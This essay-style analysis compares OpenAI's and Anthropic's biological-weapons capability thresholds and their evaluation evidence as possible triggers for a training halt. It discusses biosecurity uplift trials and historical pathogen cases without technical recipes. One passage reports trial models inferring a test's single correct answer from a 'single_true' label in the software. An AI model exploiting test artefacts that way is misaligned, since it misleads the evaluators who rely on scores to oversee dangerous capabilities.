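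Tests that use expert-written questions also overstate how much a model helps beginners, because specialists write the questions in technical language and include the details that matter. A novice has to notice which details matter, put them into a question, and then recognise a bad answer. Hong and colleagues think this explains part of the gap. Participants who used the models more did no better on the one task the researchers analysed for this, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image. Between the second week and the eighth, participants with models came to think the models helped less, while those without them became more convinced that a model would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because part of the skill is easier to learn by watching someone.

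OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) describes a related weakness in existing tests. They draw on charts and images that scientists selected for publication, so they may miss the ambiguous results of ordinary lab work. OpenAI's 100 new tasks use raw data from routine experiments, which should be more realistic, but they still measure the model's performance and not a novice's.

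The models also gave novices bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a study for SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, reviewed the participants' conversations from the laboratory trial. It found that the mid-2025 models were frequently incorrect, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only thing holding people back. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. This weakens the most reassuring reading of the trial, which is that novices failed only because they lacked hands-on skill and that better models would have changed little. If bad advice was part of the problem, that part shrinks as models improve.

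The size of the effect could also change abruptly. If a project has ten points at which a novice must get correct advice, a model that is right 60% of the time at each has about a 0.6% chance of being right at all ten. A model that is right 90% of the time has about a 35% chance, nearly sixty times higher. Real novices can notice mistakes and try again, so their chance of success would rise less steeply. But this compounding explains why a model can do well on separate questions and still get few people to the end, and why a small laboratory gain from one generation of models is weak evidence about the gain from the next.

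### What each kind of evidence implies for a trigger

If states had agreed to halt training whenever a developer treated a model as past the novice threshold, the halt would have begun in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. It is hard to see how it would have ended. Stronger models will not score worse on the same questions, two of OpenAI's four tests may already be too easy to show that any model is below the threshold, and developers have little reason to run the trials that could show a model to be safe. This trigger amounts to halting at roughly 2025 capabilities, and governments should understand that before adopting it.

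Judging by the largest trial, a trigger that required proof of uplift in a laboratory would not have fired. But that evidence was old when it appeared. The trial ended in August 2025, its results came out in February 2026, and by September both companies were selling much more capable models. Requiring proof would base the decision on models at least one generation behind the ones in training.

If states wanted something in between, they could apply the rule-out standard to trials with people, and the outcome would depend on the threshold they chose. On the pooled laboratory estimate, a trigger set at a doubling would count as crossed, but one set at 2.8-fold, the threshold Anthropic used for written plans, would not. Nobody has argued that a threshold for plans should carry over to laboratory work. A larger trial would narrow the estimate's range. An 80% chance of detecting a doubling from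 6.6% would require about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited.

A trial that counted partial progress would need fewer participants, since far more people reach an intermediate step than finish. It would also cause more false alarms, because a model may help people through the early stages and still leave nearly all of them stuck at the same late one. Whichever measure states picked, they would have to repeat the trial for each new generation of models, with refusals removed and enough time for participants to learn to use the models well. No developer now runs such trials at close to the necessary scale.

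## What the expert threshold covers and how its wording has moved

The expert threshold concerns people who can already do advanced biological work, so trials with novices reveal little about it. OpenAI and Anthropic define the threshold differently. Anthropic has also rewritten its version twice since introducing it in March 2025, each time changing which groups and which kinds of help count.

### OpenAI's two conditions

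A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in biology if it meets either of two conditions. Under the novelty condition, the model can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", such as a new agent as dangerous as those in Class A. Under the automation condition, the model, once connected to tools and equipment, can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a "regulated or novel biological threat" without human intervention.

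The automation condition requires neither an expert nor a novel agent, so automation can move a known agent from High to Critical even if the person who started the system has no scientific training. An agreement that treated "Critical" and "expert uplift" as synonyms would therefore cover either too much or too little.

The condition also fits awkwardly with OpenAI's general description of Critical capabilities as creating a "qualitatively new threat vector for severe harm with no ready precedent", because a regulated agent has a precedent. Producing one without people would be new, however. A human project needs skilled staff, any of whom may make mistakes, lose heart or go to the police. Those obstacles disappear if a machine does all the work, which is a good reason to put the case at the Critical level.

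Parts of the threshold are unclear. The automation condition covers only biological threats, whereas a "novel threat vector" could be chemical. OpenAI doesn't specify whose regulations make an agent regulated. Whether a model meets the automation condition also depends on the equipment available, so a model that falls short this year could meet it next year, even during a training halt, because somebody had built a better automated laboratory.

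OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company meets Californian and European rules, repeats both conditions almost word for word as its Tier 3. Its examples describe a more capable model than the conditions require. In the automation example, the model carries out the whole process from design and acquisition to production and deployment, but the condition itself requires only engineering or synthesis. A model that could make an agent but could not obtain the materials or release it would meet the condition without matching the example.

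The same document helps clarify how much expert uplift is acceptable, a question the Preparedness Framework leaves open. The Critical conditions use the verb "enable" without a qualifier like "meaningful" or a baseline year, both of which appear in the novice threshold. In the newer document, OpenAI assigns Tier 1, the lowest tier, to a model that gives experts "minor uplift", so it clearly tolerates some help.

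A model could go well beyond minor uplift without enabling a novel threat, for instance by making it far easier for a specialist to produce a known agent. Read literally, the High level covers that case, but OpenAI labels the people helped "novice", so a developer could argue that neither level applies.

### The rewrite OpenAI announced in August

OpenAI may soon replace this wording. On August 18, 2026, it told reporters that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because models were approaching or reaching its Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In a post the same day, OpenAI said the new approach would build on and extend beyond the current framework, and would combine monitoring, alignment and security measures across training and deployment. The post covers cyberattacks and models that act against their developers'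 wishes, but does not mention the biological thresholds.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework yet. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026) still groups the biology tests under High and Critical. Both GPT-6.2 models are rated High for biology and chemistry and Critical for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published a day after the system card, arranges its safeguards by stage, from research through internal use to external release. If the new framework is also organized by stage, the biological levels could stay unchanged or become much less important.

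States that want to use the Critical level as a trigger should therefore copy the text they mean into the agreement. If the agreement referred only to "OpenAI's Critical level", OpenAI could change an international obligation by editing its own policy. States would also have to track more than one document. When it released the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, but changes to the Preparedness Framework would not automatically change the wording in the newer document.

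### Anthropic's three versions

Anthropic added its first expert threshold, CBRN-4, in version 2.1 of its policy. In its summary of the change, Anthropic described capabilities that could "substantially uplift" the development work of "moderately resourced state programs". This left out private groups with the same resources, which is hard to justify, since a government usually has more to lose from retaliation. The threshold was otherwise broad. A state programme's development work includes known weapons as well as new ones, and CBRN-4 also covered radiological and nuclear weapons.

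Anthropic dropped the reference to states in version 3.0, its complete rewrite of February 2026. The threshold now covered models that could "significantly help threat actors", such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", create or obtain chemical or biological weapons and deploy them. Because the teams were only an example, the threshold could apply to help for anyone from a lone scientist to a government. But the weapons needed the potential for damages "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19".

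Under that last requirement, an expert team's novel agent that might kill 10 million people, about as many as COVID-19 did, would have met neither threshold. It would not have been deadly enough for the expert threshold, and the team's members had more than the basic technical background that the novice threshold covered. The word "novel" also appeared only in the entry's title, so help with a known agent would have counted under the text alone if the agent was deadly enough.

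Version 3.3, from May 2026, replaced the entry. The only reason Anthropic gave in its list of changes was "to better track the threat model of concern". The threshold now applies to models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that Anthropic regards as the main barrier to developing novel weapons. The company explains that such a model would let a well-resourced team get from design to deployment when it would otherwise have to recruit "one of a small number of world-leading specialists". According to examples in the footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs, the specialists might number in the hundreds, and "otherwise" might mean a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The harm must be at least comparable to that of COVID-19.

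| Anthropic's version | Whom the model helps | What the model does | Scale of harm | Who or what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Moderately resourced state programmes | Substantially uplifts weapons development | Not given in the summary | Private groups, however expert |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Any threat actor, such as an expert-backed team | Significantly helps to create or obtain weapons and deploy them | Far beyond COVID-19 | Weapons only as harmful as COVID-19 |
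| 3.3 (May 2026) | A well-resourced team without a leading specialist | Substitutes for the specialist | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Teams that already have a leading specialist |

The May rewrite made the threshold easier to cross by no longer requiring a weapon far worse than COVID-19, but harder to cross by requiring the model to take the specialist's place, not just give significant help. On a strict reading, a model that supplied most of what the specialist knows but failed at one stage would fall short, even if the team could manage that stage by other means. The wording also assumes that scarce expertise is the main obstacle for such teams. If money, materials or routine laboratory skill turned out to matter more, a model could cross the threshold while adding little danger.

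Anthropic did not change this entry in version 3.4, whose changelog lists five changes, mostly to the threshold for automated research and to the company's risk reports. Over fourteen months, the company had three definitions of roughly the same danger. Such revisions are reasonable for a company that is still learning what to worry about, but states have little reason to think the present wording is final.

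Meta's 2025 framework, which OpenAI credits as a partial source for its own criteria, started with a list of catastrophic outcomes and the scenarios that could lead to them. It rated a model High if the model gave significant uplift towards one of those scenarios and Critical if the model would uniquely enable one. This approach avoids sorting attackers into novices and experts before deciding whether a model is dangerous. But the rating then depends on which scenarios the company chooses, and the word "uniquely" makes the Critical level hard to reach once several companies sell similar models.

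### Few attackers and no prepared defence

At the Critical level, OpenAI is concerned that the ability to create a novel threat as severe as a Class A agent would spread. It estimates that this could cause millions of deaths, "with few available societal safeguards". Doctors can often recognise a known agent, and governments hold vaccines or drugs in reserve for some of them. For a new agent, scientists would have to develop tests, treatments and vaccines while people were falling ill. The first widely used COVID-19 vaccines took about a year to arrive, which was unusually fast.

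The number of possible attackers is far smaller than for known agents. Anthropic's definition implies that the world has been protected partly because few people have the right expertise and partly because nearly all of them are unwilling to help. Suppose there are 300 such specialists and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of agreeing to join a weapons project. The chance that at least one would agree is about 3%. If a model can do the specialist's job, the chance that a group with enough money and trained staff can get the expertise rises from about 3% to nearly 100%. Only the "hundreds" of specialists comes from Anthropic, and the odds of agreement are invented, but the example shows why replacing a rare person could matter more than making many people slightly better at their work.

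A model supplies expertise but not the intent to use it. An agent that spreads from person to person would also threaten its makers and their families, which should deter most governments and armed groups. Attempts are therefore likely to be few, but one success could be enough to cause mass death, which some groups have wanted for its own sake. A team that never meant to release its agent could also lose control of it, and OpenAI includes accidents as well as attacks in its description of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk.

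The small number of capable attackers also changes which protections matter. A team with millions of dollars can spend months trying to get past filters that stop ordinary users, or try to steal the model's weights. Anthropic therefore recommends stronger protections across the industry at this threshold, so that even well-resourced and well-staffed attackers are unlikely to defeat the safeguards reliably or cause catastrophic harm with stolen weights. This would probably mean security roughly at SL4, the fourth of RAND's five levels. Anthropic itself promises only protections at least as strong as its present ones, applied to a wider range of uses.

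### Three ways to help an expert

The definitions use different verbs for what the model does: "enable", "uplift", "significantly help" and "substitute". An example shows how much the choice of verb matters. Suppose a group with $5 million and four recent PhDs wants to create a new agent far deadlier than COVID-19. A model might help in three ways.

- **Speed.** The group has recruited a leading specialist and would succeed in six years. With the model, it succeeds in two.
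- **Replacement.** The group has no leading specialist and would never succeed. With the model, it does.
- **A new idea.** The group has a leading specialist, but nobody in the world knows an approach that would work. The model proposes one, and the specialist carries it out.

| What the model provides | OpenAI's novelty condition | Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic, since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
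| Speed | Unclear | Crossed, if saving four years is significant help | Not crossed |
| Replacement | Crossed, if the PhDs count as experts | Crossed | Crossed |
| A new idea | Crossed | Crossed | Not crossed, on a literal reading |

CBRN-4 is missing from the table because it would apply only if the group were a state programme.

OpenAI's word "enable" suggests that a model that only speeds up a group's work does not cross the threshold, since the group would have succeeded without it. Leaving speed out would be a mistake, though, because a slower project has more time to fail. Suppose that each year there is a 30% chance that the police find the group, its money runs out or its members fall out. The group then has about a 12% chance of lasting six years and a 49% chance of lasting two, so cutting the project from six years to two makes success about four times as likely. But any good research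 assistant saves specialists time, so a trigger that counted every gain in speed could be met by a model that was merely useful.

Anthropic's current wording describes replacement. Under OpenAI's wording, whether replacement counts depends on who is an expert, which the Critical conditions don't define. If a recent PhD is an expert, the model has enabled experts to develop a novel threat. If only the leading specialists are experts, the group has none, so the novelty condition strictly doesn't apply, even though the group has gone from certain failure to success. The first reading is clearly the sensible one, but an agreement should not rely on every government choosing it.

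The new idea is the most worrying of the three, because it makes possible something no one could do before. It is also the closest match to OpenAI's description of a threat without precedent, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* gives the discovery of novel agents as an example of Tier 3. Yet it doesn't fit Anthropic's current definition, which depends on whether the team would otherwise have had to recruit a leading specialist. Here the team already has one, and recruiting the rest would not have helped. A model able to outthink the specialists could often replace them too, but a model's abilities can be uneven. It might propose a good approach and still be unable to guide four PhDs through the years of work that followed.

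States could avoid these disputes by defining the threshold by its result. A model would cross it if a team with a given budget and level of training could use it to make a novel agent within a set number of years, but could not have done so with the tools of a specified past year. Evaluators would apply the test to teams with and without a leading specialist. Under a three-year limit, the model would cross the threshold in all three versions of the example, provided the replacement case also finished in time, but a model that cut the project from six years to five would not. The limit would be arbitrary, like the one that could settle borderline cases for novices, but governments would no longer need to agree on which kind of help a model had given.

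## Whether current models give experts real uplift

By early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had judged any of its models to be past the expert threshold in biology. OpenAI based its judgment mainly on tests of the model alone, and its models fell short of every mark it had set. Anthropic relied more on experts who worked with the model, and since June it has found the decision much harder. Neither company has published a trial that compares expert teams with and without a model over a long project, as the eight-week laboratory trial did for novices.

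### OpenAI's four tests

OpenAI names creative ideas and the design of new pathogens among the bottlenecks a model would have to overcome to reach the company's Critical level. The four tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) all concern design. They are harmless proxies in which the model predicts the results of experiments scientists have already done. For the three newest tests, OpenAI obtained unpublished results so that the model could not have learned the answers in training.

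| What the model predicts | OpenAI's mark | GPT-6 Astra | Astra, version not trained to refuse | GPT-5.6 Sol (earlier model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether variants of a harmless virus used in gene therapy will assemble | 0.600 | 0.528 | – | 0.529 |
| How changes to a human protein affect its function | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Which bat viruses can enter which mammals' cells | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
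| Which mutations will appear as viruses that infect bacteria evolve (lower is better) | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 | – |

On the gene-therapy test, a score of 1 means ranking every variant in the right order, and random guesses score about 0. On the protein test, the score is the share of variation in the measurements that the model's predictions explain.

No score reached its mark, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat Astra as Critical. Astra came closest on the gene-therapy test, though it did no better there than GPT-5.6 Sol. A simple method that uses a freely available protein model scores 0.288 on that test, and Astra's score is about three quarters of the way from there to the mark. On the protein test, Astra scored 0.10 higher than Sol, and two more gains of that size would reach the mark. But the version without refusal training gained only half as much, so part of Astra's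 gain may be noise.

The expert-level marks rest on weaker evidence than the novice-level ones. Specialists had taken OpenAI's novice-level tests, so the company had human scores for comparison. For the three new expert-level tests, it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and for the mutation test it also used a statistical baseline from earlier experiments. OpenAI calls the marks preliminary and says they are difficult to set. A mark of 0.60 therefore reflects informed opinion about when to start worrying, and nobody has measured whether designing a dangerous agent becomes easier at that score.

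Unlike on the virology test, the result on the gene-therapy test depends on where the threshold is set. OpenAI and Anthropic both worked with Dyno Therapeutics on their versions of the test, but Anthropic counts a result as notable if its model merely beats the freely available protein model. Every Claude model from Sonnet 4.6 onwards has done so. Astra easily beat the protein model on OpenAI's version, which would be notable under Anthropic's rule but is below OpenAI's threshold. The two companies' scores are not comparable, because OpenAI gives its models 5,000 worked examples and Anthropic gives none.

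### Why OpenAI retired two older tests

OpenAI replaced two earlier tests but reported their results one last time. In one of them, the model had to pick the only working design out of five similar ones, without being told that only one worked. OpenAI had set the threshold at 30% after surveying 20 experts. Some trial versions of the model inferred that there was a single correct answer from a label in the test software containing the phrase "single_true". With that knowledge, a model could score about 20% by guessing, two thirds of the threshold. Astra, the newer model, scored 0%, against 7.6% for Sol. The drop to zero more likely reflects a quirk of the test than a loss of skill.

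The other retired test compared the model's DNA designs with those of a free design tool, and OpenAI's threshold was winning 90% of the comparisons. Astra won 11.27% and Sol 13.7%. A second program judged which design was better, without laboratory tests. OpenAI worried that a stronger model might learn to imitate that program's mistakes, and the test could not distinguish that from getting better at biology.

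Astra was far from either mark, so dropping these tests didn't change OpenAI's verdict. The change probably made its set of tests more demanding. But OpenAI has already found serious faults in the first of the two sets of expert-level tests it has run, so the second may well have faults that nobody has spotted yet.

### What a low score can rule out

OpenAI argues that low scores are informative because the tasks are easier than real design work. On the protein test, the model sees the results for about half of the changes and has to predict the rest. A model that does this badly probably can't do open-ended design well. A high score would be weaker evidence of design ability, because a good predictor might still be unable to propose a design, plan the work or recover when an experiment fails.

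The low scores do not settle whether a model gives experts uplift, because the threshold concerns what an expert can do with the model, and an expert who needs a prediction can use specialised software. A general model may help far more with reading, planning and programming. SecureBio, which tested Astra before its release, saw clearer progress on this kind of work. It asked the version without refusal training to rebuild biological AI models from published papers, and that version reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for Sol on the same tasks. Astra was also the first model to succeed at SecureBio's protein-design task within the time and computing limits.

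The four tests also leave out OpenAI's automation condition, because prediction tasks don't measure whether a model can do the engineering without people. OpenAI has begun to explore the missing abilities in three tests from November, and Turner (2026) quotes its descriptions of them in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. In the first, the model estimates whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, using 21 results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly. In the second, OpenAI grades the model's new computational methods for accuracy and novelty. In the third, Sequitur Research measured how much of a laboratory workflow the model could carry out alone, in simulation and with harmless organisms.

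These are closer to what the Critical definition describes, although a simulated laboratory leaves out most of what goes wrong in a real one. The outside evidence also fits OpenAI's decision to keep GPT-6.2 Astra at High. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes compared with earlier models and no distinct step up in biological capability.

### Mythos 5 and the first close decision

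Anthropic announced Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. It offers the model to a small number of vetted partners and sells the public Fable 5, the same model with extra safeguards. Its *System Card* (2026) for the two models places Mythos 5 below CB-2 but calls this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". Anthropic thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could probably help a well-resourced expert team work faster on a novel weapon and materially raise the team's chances of success. It also thought the model might now be able to replace world-class experts "in a few areas".

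Help on that scale would probably have counted as significant under the wording that Anthropic replaced in May, but CB-2 now requires a model to take the specialist's place.

The evidence that worried Anthropic most came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with someone skilled in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease, including two world leaders, and three were generalists. Independent experts rated the plans of two generalist teams above those of all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. They estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

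That suggests the model had erased the specialists' advantage, but the evidence is thin. If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would take the top two places out of six one time in five. If specialists kept a small advantage, the same result could still happen by luck. No team worked without the model, so it is unclear how far ahead the specialists would normally have been on this task. The 72.5 days is the graders' guess, and the teams produced plans, not working biology.

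Other trials gave more mixed results. Five teams of three, each with a biologist, a person with operational experience and a skilled user of language models, planned catastrophic scenarios with the model's help. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. In the only one of these trials with a comparison group, seven chemists using the model did better than three with only the internet. Several specialists who probed the model for weaknesses said it had done work they would otherwise have sought from a consultant.

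Anthropic gave two main reasons for judging the model to be below the threshold. The model reliably recombined published knowledge but rarely proposed anything that reviewers considered new. It also had poor strategic judgment, tending to accept whatever plan the user proposed and sometimes carrying out plans in which it had found flaws. Anthropic added that, in its experience, AI models do worse in real work than on short, well-defined tests, and that getting good science out of them still takes a lot of expertise. Both points are reasonable, but they come from general experience, not from these trials.

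### Mythos 5.1 and 5.2

In its *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 (September 1, 2026), Anthropic again judged its model to be below CB-2, this time "with some uncertainty". Experts in chemical and biological defence, virology and biosecurity rated how much the model helped them from 0 to 4. A 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time, a 3 that it compares with consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 that it offers rare insights like those of a world leader. The biology experts' median rating was 2. Two chemistry experts put the model at about the level of a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4, the rating closest to what CB-2 describes.

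Anthropic repeated the crop exercise with five biologists (two specialists and three generalists). The specialists came out slightly ahead this time, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Specialists still noticed minor technical problems that the model had missed. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The two exercises make it fairly likely that the model removes most of the specialists' advantage on a short planning task. The change in the groups' ranking between the exercises is about what chance would produce.

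In a new exercise, some of Anthropic's science fellows used the model to try to design a novel or enhanced agent. The model contributed substantially to the design, but the reviewers rated the plans only marginally feasible. The fellows found they needed their own expertise to ask useful questions, which matches the general complaint that errors tended to go uncorrected when the user didn't know enough to challenge them.

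The experts mostly used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without refusal training, and Anthropic suspects that its weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced than the final model's. Anthropic cites those weaknesses as its reason for keeping the model below CB-2, so the trials may have made the model look further from that threshold than it is. Anthropic acknowledged that this modestly lowered its confidence.

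In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on November 9, Anthropic again left CB-2 untriggered. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes the results of Anthropic's latest expert exercises. A specialist team wrote the highest-rated report, and no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model, and in the other 14 of 16 did. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but asked what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold. Anthropic does not appear to have named one, which makes its verdicts hard to predict or check.

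### How much depends on a few people

MCNAIR's outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision agreed that the model probably does not cross CB-2. Its main criticism was that the decision depends far too heavily on the subjective ratings of perhaps fewer than ten experts. In chemistry, for example, two experts gave ratings of about 3 and one gave 0, so the median is 3. If one of the first two had also given 0, the median would have been 0.

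The reviewers also doubted one of the automated tests, a sequence-design task on which Mythos 5.1 matched leading specialists. People had two to three hours for the task, while the model had two hours of tool use and a limit of one million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). The reviewers estimated that the people had 2 to 10 times the resources, so the model's score may be too low. Anthropic's own results give this some support. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure when Anthropic allowed 24 hours and two million tokens and supplied reports from earlier attempts, though those reports may explain part of the gain.

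More experts would make the ratings steadier but slower to collect. The reviewers expect such work to become impractical as new models arrive faster, and noted that Anthropic had introduced no new automated test for CB-2 since late May. They were most concerned that Anthropic had not disclosed any independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risk before release. OpenAI did better on this point. SecureBio had access to GPT-6.2 Astra from October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release. SecureBio found that an early version rarely refused requests on one misuse test when the outer safeguards were off, and OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them. But eighteen days of early access is too short for a serious trial with experts.

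### Do these thresholds lean towards "not crossed"?

Some critics argue that the way a threshold like CB-2 is constructed favors the conclusion that a model hasn't crossed it. A company can reach that conclusion by finding one missing step, but to show a crossing it needs evidence that the model can support the whole path from design to deployment. Nobody can ethically test the whole path, so the evidence for a crossing will always look suggestive but incomplete, even if everyone involved is honest.

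Suppose the path has eight stages and a model can manage all of them. If evaluators test each stage separately, and each test detects the ability 90% of the time, the model will pass all eight only about 43% of the time. In the other roughly 57% of cases, the results will suggest a gap that doesn't exist.

Anthropic's reasoning on Mythos 5 has some of this character. After listing the weaknesses it considered most disqualifying, Anthropic added as a further limitation that it could not check whether the model's biological designs would work. Ethics prevents that check however capable the model is, so the missing evidence should not count as a reason to think a model is below the line.

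Still, Anthropic's verdict rests on more than the wording. Anthropic found original ideas and sound judgment missing, and these are much of what a world-leading specialist contributes. A missing step matters only if the team can't supply it. Recent PhDs can't easily supply ideas that only a few hundred people in the world could have, so Anthropic's strongest reason holds up. Some of its other reasons are weaker. Recent PhDs can catch arithmetic errors and misquoted papers, so those weaknesses are a poor reason to hold a model below the threshold.

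Incomplete evidence doesn't have to favor "not crossed". Companies could not test the novice path from end to end either, but they treated their models as past the novice threshold because they applied the rule-out standard. The lean toward "not crossed" comes from requiring positive proof of a long list of abilities. If Anthropic had applied the rule-out standard to CB-2, Mythos 5 would probably have counted as crossing it, since Anthropic placed the model "near the border". An agreement that copied the CB-2 definition without settling the burden of proof would therefore leave open whether its trigger had already been met in June 2026.

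Companies can test a model's cyberattack capabilities directly. OpenAI let Astra attack widely used software in a laboratory setting, and the model built a working attack on a browser in 29 hours, then adapted it to the official release in another 12. Such evidence leaves little room for dispute, and OpenAI rated the model Critical for cybersecurity. No company can run the equivalent experiment in biology, so judgments about a model's biological capabilities will always depend more on who bears the burden of proof.

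### Intermediate warning levels

The critics propose keeping the present thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels below them. Each level would track progress on one bottleneck, using data a company can collect, such as the time an expert team saves or how often people have to correct the model. Before testing, the company would decide which results trigger each level and how it would respond. Partial evidence would then count towards stronger precautions, and a company that did not strengthen them would have to explain why.

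Anthropic already acts as though such a warning level existed. It placed tighter biology restrictions on Fable 5 even though it judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, and it kept them for Fable 5.1. But because no published level required those restrictions, the company can loosen them as it sees fit. In August it cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work such as virology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). That may well have been sensible, but with a published warning level, outsiders could have checked whether the looser restrictions still met the company's own requirement.

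The first difficulty with the proposal is that the measured time saving depends on the task. If Anthropic had committed in June to a warning level at a tenfold saving, Mythos 5 would have crossed it and Mythos 5.2 would not have. Graders estimated that Mythos 5 cut 72.5 days of work to two, a 36-fold saving, and that Mythos 5.2 cut 15 days to two, a 7.5-fold saving. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.2 as an upgrade, so the lower figure almost certainly reflects the change of task. A company could deliberately lower its results in the same way by choosing tasks with less time to save.

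Having many warning levels also makes false alarms more likely. If a company ran eight independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and acted whenever any one of them fired, it would act wrongly about a third of the time. Anthropic's doubts about short tests raise a similar concern, because a model that saves days on a 16-hour exercise may save much less over a project that lasts years. These errors are acceptable if the response is an outside review or tighter access. But if a warning level triggers a training halt, it becomes the real threshold for a halt, and states would have to defend it as one.

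Warning levels still require judgment about where to set the thresholds. OpenAI's four tests are close to warning levels in practice, since each tracks part of a single bottleneck, and their thresholds came largely from opinion. But OpenAI has published those thresholds, so anyone can see how far the next model is from each one. For Anthropic's trials to work the same way, the company would have to keep the tasks and grading fixed across models, publish the result that would trigger a response, and include teams that work without the model. Without those teams, graders can only guess how much time the model saves.

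## Where a known agent ends and a novel one begins

Each threshold pairs one of two skill levels with one of two types of agent. The thresholds cover only two of the four possible pairs.

| | Known agent | Novel or enhanced agent |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Novice threshold (OpenAI's High, Anthropic's CB-1) | No threshold of its own |
| Expert | No threshold of its own | Expert threshold (OpenAI's Critical, Anthropic's CB-2) |

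Some of the companies' wording could also cover the other two cells. OpenAI's automation condition can apply to a regulated agent regardless of who starts the process, and Anthropic's novice entry refers to potentially catastrophic weapons in general, although the company presents it as covering known ones. But neither company wrote a threshold for either case, so a halt rule that copied their wording would leave both open to interpretation.

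### The two missing cells

Experts working with known agents have the longest record of the four groups. The FBI concluded that a US government biodefence scientist sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, and the state weapons programmes of the twentieth century worked mainly with agents found in nature. A model may well help specialists before it helps novices, because specialists know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. It could halve the time a specialist team needs to produce a known agent while novices still succeeded 2 times in 100, and neither threshold would be crossed.

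States could add expert uplift with known agents to a halt rule, but the halt would probably already have begun, because Anthropic judged in June 2026 that Mythos 5 could probably speed up an expert team's work on a novel weapon, and a known agent should be no harder. The same help also goes to people who develop vaccines and treatments. Vetted access is a more proportionate response, although it is far from perfect, since the scientist the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters already had official permission to work with the agent.

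The other combination that neither threshold names is novices with novel agents. It seems the most dangerous of the four because there would be many possible attackers and no prepared defence. In Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?*, the legal scholar Doni Bloomfield raises the possibility that future AI agents could coach non-experts in biological design. In most cases the expert threshold would already cover such a model, because advice that could help a novice make a novel agent could also help an expert make one.

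A halt rule based on both thresholds could miss a model that teaches novices to repeat an alteration specialists have already made without AI. The model would give experts nothing new, so it would not cross the expert threshold. If the altered agent didn't count as known, the model would not cross the novice threshold either. The size of this gap depends on where states draw the line between known and novel agents.

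### Three cases from before AI

In October 2005 US government scientists and their colleagues reported that they had rebuilt the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, reviewed the work and supported publication. That same month the government added the rebuilt virus to its list of select agents, the pathogens and toxins whose possession it regulates.

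The 1918 influenza virus was known in the sense that historians had documented its effects, but no live copy had been available for decades. The population was also better protected than in 1918. Many people had some immunity because related strains had circulated since then, and animal studies found that modern influenza drugs and vaccines protected against the virus.

In 2017 a Canadian team reported that it had remade horsepox, a virus that may no longer exist in nature and that scientists don't consider a serious danger to people. The team published the work in 2018 and presented it as a step towards a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics objected that it showed smallpox itself could be remade. Both viruses are known agents. Governments hold smallpox vaccine, but routine vaccination ended around 1980, so most people alive today have no immunity. Under a halt rule based only on horsepox, the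 project would have counted as work on a known, mild virus, even though the same ability applied to a much more dangerous relative.

The third dispute concerned an enhanced agent. In 2011 two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. The advisory board asked the journals to withhold details, and influenza researchers agreed to pause such work. In 2012 the board accepted revised versions of the papers, though it was divided over one of them, and both appeared that year. Hardly anyone had immunity to this type of influenza, but governments had limited stocks of vaccine against earlier H5N1 strains, and existing drugs still worked.

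In 2011 those strains were clearly enhanced agents made by experts. Since 2012 they could also fairly be called known agents, because they exist and scientists have documented their properties. If a model now helped a novice repeat the work, it would cross the novice threshold if the strains count as known, but possibly neither threshold if they still count as enhanced. Because an agent's status can change in this way, any definition of "known" needs to include a date.

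### Five ways to draw the line

US officials have tried several definitions. Wolinetz (2024) told a Senate committee that each policy on this research was a response to the threat people perceived at the time, which helps explain why the definitions differ so much.

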